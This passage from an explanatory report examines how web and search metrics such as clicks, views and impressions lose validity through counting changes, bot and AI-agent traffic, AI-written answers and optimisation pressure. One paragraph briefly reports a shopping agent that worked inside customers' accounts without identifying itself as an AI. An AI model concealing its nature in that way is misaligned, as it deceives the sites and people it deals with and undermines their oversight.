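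Changes to Google's search product may partly explain the model's errors. Google announced in June 2011 that it was suggesting additional searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever and cough. A person who searched for flu might follow a suggestion to search for flu treatments, which would raise the query count even though nobody else had fallen ill. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, did rise and fall with the model's errors, but this evidence is circumstantial. Google never published the list of queries, so outsiders could neither check whether the model used these searches nor estimate the flu level without them.

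A simple correction would have removed much of the error. Over the same period, Google's estimates had an average error of 0.486, compared with 0.311 for a forecast based only on older CDC figures and the time of year. A model that combined this forecast with Google's estimates and their recent errors reduced the average to 0.232. The queries still contained information about flu, but their relation to doctor visits had changed.

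Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, judged the service less harshly. The CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports arrive, so they compared Google's estimates with the figures officials had at the time. Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first releases outside 2012–13, and 33 times in 2012–13. They then trained a model to predict each week's final figure from Google's latest estimates and the three most recent official ones. This reduced the squared error by 44% in the ordinary seasons, and from 5.753 to 0.617 in 2012–13. Kandula and Shaman conclude that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first releases. That is less certain, because the corrected estimates' error of 0.215 lies between the two errors the paper gives for those releases, 0.143 and 0.301.

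*Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* tested a model that constantly re-estimated how current flu levels related to searches and past flu levels. Adding the search data reduced the error by 16% to 53% compared with using past flu levels alone, depending on how much history the model used.

Such corrections need official figures that continue to be published. Google stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015, but the CDC continued its count. A search engine that infers satisfaction from clicks has no separate measure of satisfaction to check against unless it keeps collecting one.

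### New definitions of a view and an impression

YouTube has changed its public view count several times since early 2025. On 31 March 2025, it began to count a view of a Short, its short vertical video format, each time the video starts or replays, with no minimum watch time. In April 2026, it added views of image posts in the Shorts feed to channel totals. On 24 August 2026, it extended the new rule to all formats, so a long video that autoplays on the home page or plays when someone hovers over it now counts as viewed from the first frame (YouTube, 2026). According to Engadget's *YouTube public view counts will likely get higher starting next week*, the company said creators found its several counting systems confusing.

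YouTube still reports the old count as "engaged views", which includes only views where the viewer clicks or watches past the first seconds. It says the August change does not affect recommendations or creators' pay, and that most of its analytics still use engaged views. The change is mainly a risk for people who use the public count. Suppose a video starts 100,000 times, 60,000 of those starts qualify as engaged views, and 3,000 people press "like". Likes per view fall from 5% under the old definition to 3% under the new one, though nobody has behaved differently. A researcher who tracks likes per view as a sign of quality would see a large decline on 24 August.

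Counting can also change without an announcement. In *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy*, the video maker Geerling reported that views of his videos fell by 40–50% in a month from mid-August 2025. Likes, comments and revenue held steady, so revenue per thousand views almost doubled. This pattern suggests that people were still watching but YouTube had stopped counting some of their views. Geerling suspected ad-blocking software, but his own data and conversations with others do not establish the cause.

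Website owners had a similar problem with impressions, the number of times a link to their site appears in Google's results. Google reports this number in Search Console. Adding "num=100" to a search address used to produce a page with 100 results. Companies that track rankings collected data from these pages automatically, and every site on the page received an impression, even one in 99th place. Google disabled the option between 12 and 14 September 2025.

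*Google Removes &num=100 Parameter* (Gargula, 2025) illustrates the effect with a page that receives 100 impressions from people at position 8 and 500 from bots at position 67. Its average position is (100 × 8 + 500 × 67) / 600, or 57.2. Without the bots it is 8. If the page also receives 10 clicks, removing the bots raises its clickthrough rate from 1.7% to 10%, although no person sees or does anything different. Of the 319 sites Gargula examined, 87.7% lost impressions, according to Goodwin's *77% of sites lost keyword visibility after Google removed num=100*. The timing fits the bot explanation, but before-and-after totals cannot show how many of the lost impressions came from bots.

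This drop occurred while a separate fault was pushing impression counts up. Google's *Data anomalies in Search Console*, a public log of reporting problems, reports that a logging error made impressions inaccurate from 13 May 2025 to 27 April 2026. A Google spokesperson told Goodwin that the numbers had been too high (*Google is fixing a Search Console bug that inflated impression counts*). The log gives no estimate of the excess, so a site owner cannot tell how much of a change in autumn 2025 came from the error and how much from the missing bots. If Google leaves the old figures as they are, comparisons with the same week a year earlier will be wrong until late April 2027.

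Google's first notice said that the error affected only impressions. The current version adds clickthrough rate and average position, which both depend on impressions. Clicks were correct throughout. During 2025 many site owners saw impressions rise while clicks fell, which they called the "great decoupling". A common explanation was that answers on the results page were replacing visits. Inflated impressions can widen such a gap without any change in behaviour, but they cannot explain a fall in clicks.

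### Bots and personal agents

Automated visitors are an old problem for web metrics, and AI has added new kinds. *FP-Agent* (2026) distinguishes crawlers that collect training data, crawlers that build search indexes, assistants that fetch a page to answer someone's question, and browsing agents that carry out tasks on websites. Browsing agents are the most likely to affect behavioural metrics, because they click, scroll and buy much as a person would.

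Published totals for web traffic do not count AI agents separately. *terms.txt* (2026) cites the security company Imperva, which attributed 51% of web traffic to automated clients in 2024 and over 53% in 2025, but these figures include programs that exchange data without loading a page. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites network data in which AI crawling triggered by a user's action grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. That growth rate does not show what share of clicks on a search engine or a shop comes from agents.

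Agents also don't always identify themselves. *Get In, Decide, Prove* describes a dispute between a retailer and the developer of a shopping agent that worked inside customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI. In August 2026 a US appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction the retailer had won. Detecting agents from their behaviour is possible but error-prone. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) gave people, scripted bots and language-model agents the same three shopping tasks. People showed the most varied combinations of actions and bots the most repetitive, with agents often in between. One of its classifiers labelled 47 bot visits as agents, another labelled 46 bot visits as agents, and a third labelled 7 agent visits as bots.

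There is less evidence about how agents affect metrics. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that coding agents typically make only one or two requests per session on software documentation sites. These visits raise the bounce rate, the share of visitors who leave after one page. Analysts often treat a high bounce rate as a sign of failure, but the agent may have found what its user needed.

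Two studies used Moltbook, a social network where every account belongs to an AI agent. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) trained a click model, which predicts what users will choose, on the agents' upvotes. They sorted agents by signals such as verified email addresses and reputation, then gradually replaced well-validated agents in the training data with poorly validated ones. When poorly validated agents made up half the data, the model's accuracy fell from 0.640 to 0.586. Guessing scores 0.5, so the model lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. The data covered 12 days of votes and included no human users, so the experiment does not show how agents would affect a log of human clicks. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) infers that unidentified agents on a human platform could lower nDCG for personalised recommenders,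 because agents may lack stable tastes, but it does not measure this on such a platform.

An operator can still put a limit on the damage to a rate. If agents make a share s of all searches,

observed clickthrough = (1 − s) × human clickthrough + s × agent clickthrough

Suppose people click in 40% of searches and agents never click. If agents grow from 2% to 10% of searches, clickthrough falls from 39.2% to 36%, even though people behave as before. Whatever the agents do, the observed rate cannot differ from the human rate by more than the agents' share of searches. A team that can show agents make at most 1% of searches therefore knows they have distorted clickthrough by no more than one percentage point. The distortion in queries per user has no such limit, because a single script can issue thousands of queries.

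Bots can also bias an A/B test if they affect one group more than the other. Analysts look for this by checking for a sample ratio mismatch, which *How to Measure Your App* (2020) defines as a significant difference between the planned and observed proportions of users in the groups. In a case from *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022), the new version of a service was slower than the old one. Bots using it acted more slowly, so the filter no longer classified many of them as bots. The number of users in the two groups differed by about 3% overall, and by about 5% among those who reached the part of the service under test. Without the mismatch alert, the team might have read the extra bot sessions as a gain in engagement.

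### What to check, in order

The early checks need only existing records, while the last may take weeks.

1. Read the definition history. It should list every change to the metric's formula, the wording of rating scales, page layout and bot filters, with dates. A metric that jumps on the day of such a change needs no theory about users until someone has ruled the change out. The check should cover every ratio that uses the affected count. Google's public log reaches back only 3 to 16 months, so anyone who relies on it should keep a copy.

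2. Test the logging coverage. Compare the count with records that reach the company by another route, such as payments or comments. Then split it by browser, device and app version. A loss confined to one browser suggests a fault in collection, since a change in taste would rarely stop there.

3. Compare group sizes in current experiments. If a test should divide a million users evenly but records 502,000 and 498,000, the larger group exceeds its expected size by four standard deviations (2,000 / 500). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 16,000 tests. Equal groups do not prove that the log is sound, because a fault that affects both versions alike leaves the ratio unchanged.

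4. Estimate the share of automated traffic before and after the metric moved. Declared bots give only a minimum. Labelling a random sample of sessions by hand can help to estimate the rest, though with some error, and the formula above then shows how far agents could have shifted a rate.

5. Run the old and new counts on the same traffic. YouTube's engaged views make this possible for creators who use its analytics. The comparison should cover each kind of content separately, because a rule that counts the first frame adds more views to videos that people skip than to videos they choose. If the new count jumps and the old one stays level, the definition caused the jump. If the old count moves as well, the new definition cannot be the whole explanation.

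## Checking whether clicks still indicate success in search

After ruling out a change in how a behaviour is counted, a team still has to check whether the behaviour's meaning has changed. Clicks on search results are the best-documented example. Search engines began answering simple questions on the results page in the 2000s, and since 2024 AI has written many of the answers. A search without a click may therefore mean that the user found nothing useful or that the results page quickly answered the question.

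### Early evidence on searches without clicks

Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, introduced the term "good abandonment" for searches that succeed without a click because the results page answers the query. The three Google researchers took 3,600 abandoned queries from a week of the company's logs in autumn 2008. A query counted as abandoned if the user neither clicked a result nor searched again within 24 hours. They first judged from each query whether an ideal results page could have answered it. It could answer "1 USD in GBP", for example, but not "free ringtones", because the user wants the download itself.

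In the United States, 55% of the queries abandoned on phones passed this test, compared with 32% of those abandoned on computers. The figures were 50% and 23% in China, and 32% and 19% in Japan. The researchers found that the pages Google actually returned clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of the answerable computer queries.

Li and colleagues suggest that phone users more often wanted a short fact and avoided opening web pages, which were slow and awkward on the phones of the time. A missing click was therefore weaker evidence of failure on a phone than on a computer. As searches moved to phones, the meaning of a clickthrough rate that pooled both devices would have changed even if nothing had changed on either device.

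They intended the percentages as upper limits, but they had only the queries and could not ask the users what they wanted. While watching a basketball game, one of them searched for "iupui" to learn which university the letters stood for, and read the name in the results without clicking. Under their rules, the query counted as needing a click because people who type a name like that usually want the site.

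Other early studies tested whether clicks reveal which ranking is better. Radlinski and Craswell (2010), in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, describe an earlier experiment on a collection of academic articles. Time to first click, the rank of the clicked result and the share of abandoned queries did not reliably follow ranking quality, even when the rankings differed greatly. Clicks did identify the better ranking when the researchers used interleaving, which merges two rankings into one list by taking results from each in turn. The ranking whose results attract more clicks is judged better. The same user sees results from both rankings on the same page, so a general decline in clicking affects both equally.

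Radlinski and Craswell tested interleaving on five pairs of rankings from a large commercial search engine. For very small differences in quality, 50,000 searches with a click were about as reliable as human labels for 5,000 queries. But the method ignores searches without a click, so better text under each link would not count as an improvement if it meant people no longer needed to open the page.

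### How AI-written answers change clicking

In May 2024, Google added AI Overviews, summaries that usually appear above the links, to ordinary search in the United States. The best evidence on their effect comes from a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and recorded their browsing for two weeks with a browser extension. The extension removed every overview for 374 of them and moved the links up to fill the space, left Google unchanged for 396, and sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search interface.

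Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw the overview clicked on outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose overviews the extension had removed. The share of searches with no outside click was 72% with overviews and 54% without. When Google had no overview to show, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66), as they should if the overviews caused the difference. The researchers later revised the estimates slightly. In an article on the new version, Agarwal and Sen reported that overviews reduced outside clicks by 39.8% and increased searches without one by 34.5%.

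The overview reduced clicks mainly when it appeared at the top of the page, where clicks per search were 0.32 with it and 0.60 without. When it appeared lower down, they were 0.68 and 0.69. However, Google decides the position, so the two kinds of search may differ in other ways. The experiment also did not include phones, where Li and colleagues had found good abandonment most common.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) is an observational study of browsing records from 900 US adults in March 2025. Users clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. Users clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits.

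Queries that attract an overview may still differ from other queries in ways the controls miss. Chapekis and colleagues also retrieved the results pages on 10 and 11 April, after the browsing, so some users may not have seen the overview recorded for their search. The click rates in the two studies are not comparable either. Without an overview, 15% of visits led to a click in one study and 46% of searches did in the other. This gap may be partly due to Chapekis and colleagues counting a click only if the next page matched a link on the results page they retrieved in April.

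Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured how Google's AI Overviews affected traffic to Wikipedia. They compared monthly visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German, and made a similar comparison with French. Google had not yet introduced overviews by default in the European countries where most readers of the German and French editions live. From May to December 2024, English traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French.

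These losses are much smaller than 40%, but they average over many readers who never saw an overview. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If overviews reached only US readers, appeared in 18% of their searches (the share Chapekis and colleagues found in 2025), and removed 39.8% of the clicks from those searches, the total loss would be 0.40 × 0.18 × 0.398, or 2.9%. If overviews appeared in 42% of searches, as in the experiment, the loss would be 6.7%. The Wikipedia estimates lie between these two figures, so the studies are compatible.

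### Why fewer clicks do not settle the question

Agarwal and Sen also asked participants how satisfied they were with Google, how good the information was and how easily they found it. The table covers all searches, including those without an overview.

| | Overviews removed | Google as usual | AI Mode for every search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside clicks per search | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Searches without an outside click | 50% | 60% | 70% |
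| Average answers to the three questions, out of 5 | 4.0–4.1 | 4.0–4.1 | 2.9–3.2 |

Overviews reduced clicks by 19% without any measurable change in satisfaction. AI Mode reduced them by a further 31%, and satisfaction was about a point lower. The comparison with AI Mode is less reliable because many people in that group left the study or installed software to avoid the new interface. Those who stayed were probably more satisfied, so the true gap in satisfaction may be larger. A click log would show a decline in both cases, but not that satisfaction was lower in only one of them.

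The survey may also have missed a benefit, because each participant gave only one set of ratings for two weeks of searching. Over 95% of those in the first two groups either noticed no change to the page or were unsure, and someone who saves ten seconds on a question may not remember it when rating Google as a whole. Ratings collected immediately after individual searches could detect such a benefit.

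The end of a browsing session is as ambiguous as a missing click. Chapekis and colleagues found that users ended their session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. These users may have found their answer or given up. The study also counted a session as ended once the user had left the browser for five seconds, so some of them may only have paused to reply to a message.

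### What publishers and Google make of the figures

Clicks are close to what publishers ultimately want, since visits bring advertising revenue and subscribers. Clicks can therefore remain a valid measure of what search is worth to a newspaper after they have stopped measuring what it is worth to searchers. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, argues that the experiment supplies the evidence a US judge found missing in September 2025, when he declined to give publishers a way to keep their work out of Google's AI products. She concludes that overviews take traffic and give users nothing. The experiment supports the claim about traffic well. The survey doesn't establish that users get nothing, though it also gives no sign that searchers suffered from clicking less.

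Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", after which the user does not quickly return to the results. She also noted that someone who asks when the next full moon is may be content with the answer on the results page. Reid published no figures. In the experiment, people who clicked through stayed on websites equally long and left them equally quickly whether or not they saw overviews, which is evidence against a gain in quality.

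Clicks per search can fall while total clicks hold steady if people search more. Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in the number of searches, but their estimate is imprecise. People without overviews made 5 fewer searches than the control group's average of 98, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22 fewer to 12 more. Any extra searching did not make up for the lost clicks during the two-week experiment. On searches that triggered an overview, people who never saw one made 7.6 more clicks, on a base of 16. The experiment was too short to capture new users or habits that take a year to form.

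Publishers' traffic figures vary widely. Tobitt (2026) reports in *'Search isn't dead, it's fragmenting'* that Google traffic to publishers fell by a third worldwide in the year to November 2025, according to the analytics firm Chartbeat. Data from another firm, Similarweb, show a fall of only 2.5% in 2025 across the 40,000 largest websites in the United States, with newspapers down 11% and world news up 4%. Such before-and-after totals also reflect the news agenda and competition from other platforms.

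The same publisher can report a sharp fall in clickthrough rate and little effect on overall traffic. According to AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic*, Mail Online's average clickthrough rate fell from 13% to 5% on desktop and from 20% to 7% on mobile when an AI overview appeared at the top of the page. Yet Carly Steven, the publisher's search strategy director, told Tobitt that the overall effect on traffic was small. Most of its search visitors include the brand's name in their query, and more than half of its users come to the site directly.

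Since 1 December 2026, Google has shown website owners how many clicks they receive from AI Overviews and AI Mode. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* reports that Britain's competition regulator had ordered Google to provide such figures by 3 December. Google says half of the sites that appear in its AI features every day have a higher clickthrough rate there than in search overall. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* describes a consultant's check of ten sites, which found a rate of 2.7% for AI features and 7.1% for web search overall. Both findings can be correct, because Google counts every site once and the consultant gave more weight to sites with more impressions.

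The new clickthrough rates differ greatly between kinds of page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* quotes an analysis of more than 30 sites in which giveaways often had rates of 13–21%, while collections of quotations and greetings were near 0%. People have to visit a site to enter a giveaway, but they can read a quotation in the AI's answer. The rates therefore reflect whether the task requires a visit, and a rate near zero could mean the answer was either perfect or useless. Clickthrough rates can also fall because impressions grow. A media executive told Digiday's *Media Briefing* that this had halved the rate at one of his company's sites from the previous year, although clicks had held up reasonably well.

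### Session Success Rate

To know whether its users succeed, a search company has to interpret searches without a click. *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) described predicting good abandonment, where a user succeeds without clicking, as a hard problem that several teams had already studied. The most complete recent attempt to interpret these searches is Microsoft's Session Success Rate (SSR), which Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) designed for A/B tests in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*.

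The team first collected human judgments of search sessions. It grouped the sessions by device, length and how common the queries were, then sampled at random within each group. The sample included a larger share of phone sessions and sessions with several queries than ordinary traffic contains, because these are harder to interpret. Trained judges studied the sequence of queries, the clicks, the time spent on each page and a video recording of the session, then decided whether each query and the session as a whole had succeeded. Every item received at least two judgments.

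| Judges' verdict | Queries with a click | Abandoned queries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 4,684 (93.5%) | 1,008 (53.2%) |
| Unsuccessful | 325 (6.5%) | 887 (46.8%) |
| Total | 5,009 | 1,895 |

Counting every click as a success and every abandoned query as a failure would misclassify 6.5% of the clicked queries and 53.2% of the abandoned ones. These are not the rates in ordinary traffic, because hard sessions are over-represented. Comparing them with the 32% and 55% that Li and colleagues found in the United States doesn't reveal a trend either, because that study counted only queries that ended a search, while in Microsoft's data users may search again immediately after an abandoned query.

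The team used the labels to train models that need only logs, not video. For a query with a click, the signs of success are a longer stay on the opened page, little scanning of the results and no struggling reformulation, which is a rewording that suggests the user is having trouble. A short stay followed by more struggling indicates failure. For an abandoned query, the signs of success are real attention to the results page, no immediate scrolling down, little scanning of lower results and no struggling reformulation. The models combine these signs. A user who spends a minute on the page may be reading the answer or looking for one, and scrolling and rewording help distinguish the two.

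The score for a session is the average over its queries:

SSR = (sum of the predictions for each query) / (number of queries)

A session's score is the average of its query scores, where the model counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0. A session with one failed query and two successful ones therefore scores 2/3. The team also tried calling a session successful if any query succeeded, or if the last one did, but the average agreed best with the judges. The average also gives a lower score when a user needs more attempts, so a user who succeeds only on the third attempt gets 1/3 rather than 1. More elaborate formulas gained little and were harder to audit.

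### How accurate the model is

Most queries in the sample succeeded, so a model that always predicts success is right 82% of the time. Hwang and colleagues therefore emphasise balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a method identifies, on which always predicting success scores 0.50. The figures below come from sessions not used to train the model, except for the two click-rule rows, which are derived from the judges' verdicts above.

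| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All queries: simple click rule | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| All queries: SSR's model | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Abandoned queries: simple click rule | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Abandoned queries: an earlier abandonment rule | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Abandoned queries: SSR's model | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Whole sessions: SSR's model | 0.89 | 0.68 |

Over all queries, the simple click rule does slightly better than the model. Hwang and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because it cannot distinguish good from bad within either group of queries. That is a weak reason to exclude it for judging a single search from this sample, since the rule is easier to compute and no less accurate, but it is a strong reason for experiments. If a better answer turns failed abandonments into successful ones, the success rate measured by the click rule doesn't change, and if the answer also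 replaces some clicks, the measured rate falls.

The model's errors shrink such an improvement but need not hide it. Suppose the model correctly identifies 68% of successful and 68% of failed abandonments. If a share p of abandoned queries succeed, the model will report

0.68p + 0.32(1 − p) = 0.32 + 0.36p

When the true share rises from 50% to 60%, the reported share rises from 50% to 53.6%, which is the correct direction but about a third of the real change. This holds only if the model makes the same errors on both versions of the page. A new layout that makes everyone scroll sooner would lower the predicted success of abandoned queries even if just as many people found their answer.

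Microsoft tries to catch such cases by checking whether both versions supply the data needed to calculate SSR and whether the groups have the expected sizes. If a change affects which signals are available, analysts use measures of reformulation or established metrics instead. These checks detect missing data but not a change in what an available signal means, so Hwang and colleagues also call for periodic human review.

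### Comparing SSR with other metrics in experiments

Bing adopted sessions per user, a slow but trusted metric, after the ranking bug. The team compared SSR with this metric in 12 experiments where sessions per user had moved significantly.

| Type of change | Same direction | SSR not significant | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking or presentation of results | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Other changes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
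| All | 7 | 4 | 1 |

If SSR's direction were random, it would agree with the reference metric in at least seven of the eight significant cases about 3.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that SSR is valid for ranking changes, but very little evidence that it is valid for other changes, such as those to advertising. The reference metric is itself a proxy, so either metric could have been wrong in the one case where they disagreed. Sessions per user also gave a clear result in all 12 cases, whereas a team would rely on SSR mainly when sessions per user does not.

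Those cases are common. Across about 4,000 other experiments, SSR moved significantly about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user. Microsoft reports that this let teams assign less traffic to each test and run more tests. But a metric that reacted to harmless layout changes would also move often, so the 4,000 experiments add nothing to the evidence from the 12 experiments about whether SSR moves in the right direction.

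Hwang and colleagues describe two ranking experiments in which clicks alone would have misled the team. In one, click metrics improved, but SSR indicated that fewer people were finding answers without clicking. Overall success did not change significantly, so the apparent gain was a trade-off. In the other, an older click-based metric declined while good abandonment improved, and longer-run engagement showed no sign of harm. A team that trusted clicks might have launched the first change and rejected the second. Microsoft instead investigated both further. The main evidence that clicks were misleading is SSR itself, and no one reports checking its results by asking users.

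The judges also inferred success from dwell time, scrolling and rewording, without asking users. The model uses much the same signals, so it can make the same mistakes as the judges. The clearest risk is an AI answer that is fluent but wrong. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit of searches about pregnancy and baby care in which AI overviews gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings. A parent who believes such an answer and closes the page looks successful to both the judges and the model, and would probably report being satisfied in a survey. If the target includes being correctly informed, someone has to check whether the answers are accurate.

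### Search without a ranked list

A conversational interface such as AI Mode may have no list to click or scan. It is also unclear what to count as one search, because a follow-up message can be a new question, a correction or a thank-you. Agarwal and Sen counted the opening query and everything after it as one search, which gave them 12,507 searches in AI Mode. They note that this may overstate clicks per search, because one conversation can contain several questions, but clicks were still lowest in AI Mode. A team therefore needs to decide what counts as one task before comparing conversations with results pages. Human judges can mark where each task begins and ends.

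Some of SSR's signals would still be useful in conversational search. Rewording the same question probably still indicates that a user is struggling, but scrolling past results has no obvious equivalent. Judges could label whole conversations as Microsoft's judges labelled sessions, and the team could train a new model on those labels, but it could not assume that the old error rates still applied.

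On commercial platforms, completed tasks such as purchases or bookings can replace clicks as the measure of success. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study of Meituan, a Chinese platform for local services, in which AI-written search increased purchases. They cite another from a travel platform, where an assistant that reasoned at length led to fewer searches and bookings than one that did not. A booking means the same thing whether the customer found the hotel in a list or in a conversation, so it can be used to compare the two interfaces. It is still a proxy for the customer's interests, since a persuasive assistant could sell rooms that guests regret. Cancellations and complaints would help reveal this.

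Most user questions don't lead to a purchase or a booking. For these, the most direct evidence of success comes from briefly asking a random sample of users, soon after the conversation, whether they got what they needed. The timing and the sample both matter. In the AI Mode group, for example, a survey at the end of two weeks mainly reached people who had been willing to stay.

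## Working out how optimisation weakens a metric

The meaning of clicks on search results changed mainly because search engines changed the results page. A metric can also lose validity because a company uses it as an objective. A ranking that favours whatever earns the most clicks or minutes affects which items people see, how they behave and what producers make. Each of these effects can change what a click or a minute indicates about value.

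### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In the regressional variant, the metric equals the target plus random noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky noise. This happens with any inexact metric. For example, some of the week's most-watched videos will owe their place on the list partly to luck, and on average the listed videos will be less good than their scores suggest.

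The extremal variant occurs when the relation between a metric and its goal holds over the ordinary range but fails at the extremes. Among ten-minute videos, longer watch time may be a good sign of interest. But if ranking by watch time promotes ten-hour compilations, many of the recorded minutes may come from people who have left the room with the video still playing.

In the causal variant, the operator's action breaks the link between metric and target. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything. Similarly, a video site that autoplays the next video will record more plays, even though viewers' interest in the videos has not increased.

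The adversarial variant involves someone whose goals differ from the operator's. For example, a publisher paid by the click may write headlines that withhold the main fact, so that readers have to open the article to learn it.

Of these, only automatic play and teasing headlines are metric drift in the strict sense, because they change what a play or a click implies about value. Noise makes top-ranked items disappointing even when the relation between metric and target stays the same, and an analyst who knows how noisy the metric is can allow for it. The ten-hour videos reveal a part of that relation that nobody had tested.

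### A model of empty appeal

A small invented model shows how producers can raise a metric while users get less. Let

E = V + N

where E is an item's engagement, V is its value to users and N is appeal unrelated to value, such as a striking thumbnail. V and N are independent and normally distributed around zero, and V has variance 1. For an item with engagement E,

expected value = E / (1 + Var(N))

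Suppose Var(N) is 1 at first. The variance of E is then 2 and its standard deviation is 1.41. An item two standard deviations above average, which beats about 98% of items, has an engagement of 2.83 and an expected value of 1.41. Then some producers learn to add empty appeal, and Var(N) rises to 3. The standard deviation of E becomes 2, so an item two standard deviations above average now has an engagement of 4.0 but an expected value of only 1.0.

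| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of empty appeal | 1 | 3 |
| Correlation between engagement and value | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Engagement of the selected item | 2.83 | 4.00 |
| Expected value of the selected item | 1.41 | 1.00 |

Engagement has risen by 41% and value has fallen by 29%. For an item k standard deviations above average in engagement, engagement is k × √(1 + Var(N)) and expected value is k / √(1 + Var(N)). Their product is always k², so when empty appeal multiplies engagement by some factor, it divides expected value by the same factor.

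The loss depends on producers adding different amounts of appeal. If every producer adds one unit, the order of the items stays the same. The selected item then has an engagement of 3.83, and its expected value is still 1.41. The metric has drifted, because a given score now implies less value, but users are no worse off.

The result also depends on the variance of V staying the same. If producers compete by improving their items, so that Var(V) rises to 3 while Var(N) stays at 1, the selected item again has an engagement of 4.0, but its expected value is 3.0. Engagement has the same distribution as when producers added empty appeal, so we cannot tell from the engagement log which of the two happened.

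The result also depends on V and N being independent, but producers who are good at thumbnails may also make better videos. If V and N have a correlation of about 0.36 after the change, the expected value of the selected item is still 1.41, and a higher correlation raises it. The result depends on the normal distribution as well, because it makes extreme amounts of empty appeal rare. If a few items had far more empty appeal than would be likely under a normal distribution, they could fill the top of the ranking and be worth little more than an average item.

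A fixed cut-off would not protect users, because an item with an engagement of exactly 2.83 has an expected value of 1.41 before the change and 0.71 after it.

### Engagement that misses the size of a benefit

Engagement can be a poor objective even if nobody manipulates it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows two items at each visit, and the user chooses one or neither. Popular items give every user a base utility, or benefit, of 1. Niche items give most users −1 but give a small share p of users (1 − p)/p, so the average utility of a niche item is zero. If p is 1%, one user in a hundred gets 99 from a niche item. The model adds random variation to each option, and the user picks the best. Engagement counts only whether the user chose an item.

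With two popular items on the page, users choose one in 84.5% of visits. If the platform replaces one of them with a niche item, the figure falls to 75.5% for ordinary users and rises to almost 100% for fans. Fans' engagement can rise by at most 15.5 percentage points, however much they benefit, and fans are too rare to make up for the loss among everyone else. Besbes and colleagues prove that if p is small enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items, which also prevents it from learning who the fans are.

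Their remedy is to begin by showing each new user a mix of one popular and one niche item. The platform updates its estimate of the probability that the user is a fan, and keeps showing the mix as long as this estimate is at least p. Otherwise, it switches to popular items only. When fans are very rare, one visit in which the user doesn't pick the niche item usually triggers the switch. The mix therefore reduces each ordinary user's engagement for little more than one visit, and this loss matters less the more the platform cares about future visits. The table compares the mix with showing only popular items, as p approaches zero.

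| Weight of each visit relative to the one before | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the first visit counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

A team that judged the mix by engagement alone would see either no significant difference or a small loss, and would reject it.

The 53% gain goes entirely to the fans. With p at 1%, the other 99 users in every hundred lose slightly, and a survey of how many people were satisfied would barely show the improvement. The figure is large because it adds up utility across people, and a few of them benefit enormously.

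Besbes and colleagues also simulated less extreme distributions of taste, on a platform that had no advance information about those distributions. The platform showed a mix of the two types of item for a fixed number of visits, then showed whichever type the user had chosen more often. Engagement and utility still conflicted when few enough users liked niche items, and a platform that took the future into account again produced much more utility with only slightly less engagement. The model leaves out boredom and changing tastes, and its numbers do not come from a real platform.

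### Predictions that change their own outcome

A popularity ranking is a prediction that people will like certain items, and it gives those items more exposure. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey of the field, *Performative Prediction*, contrasts video recommendations, which can be self-fulfilling, with traffic forecasts, which can defeat themselves when drivers all switch to the road that was predicted to be empty.

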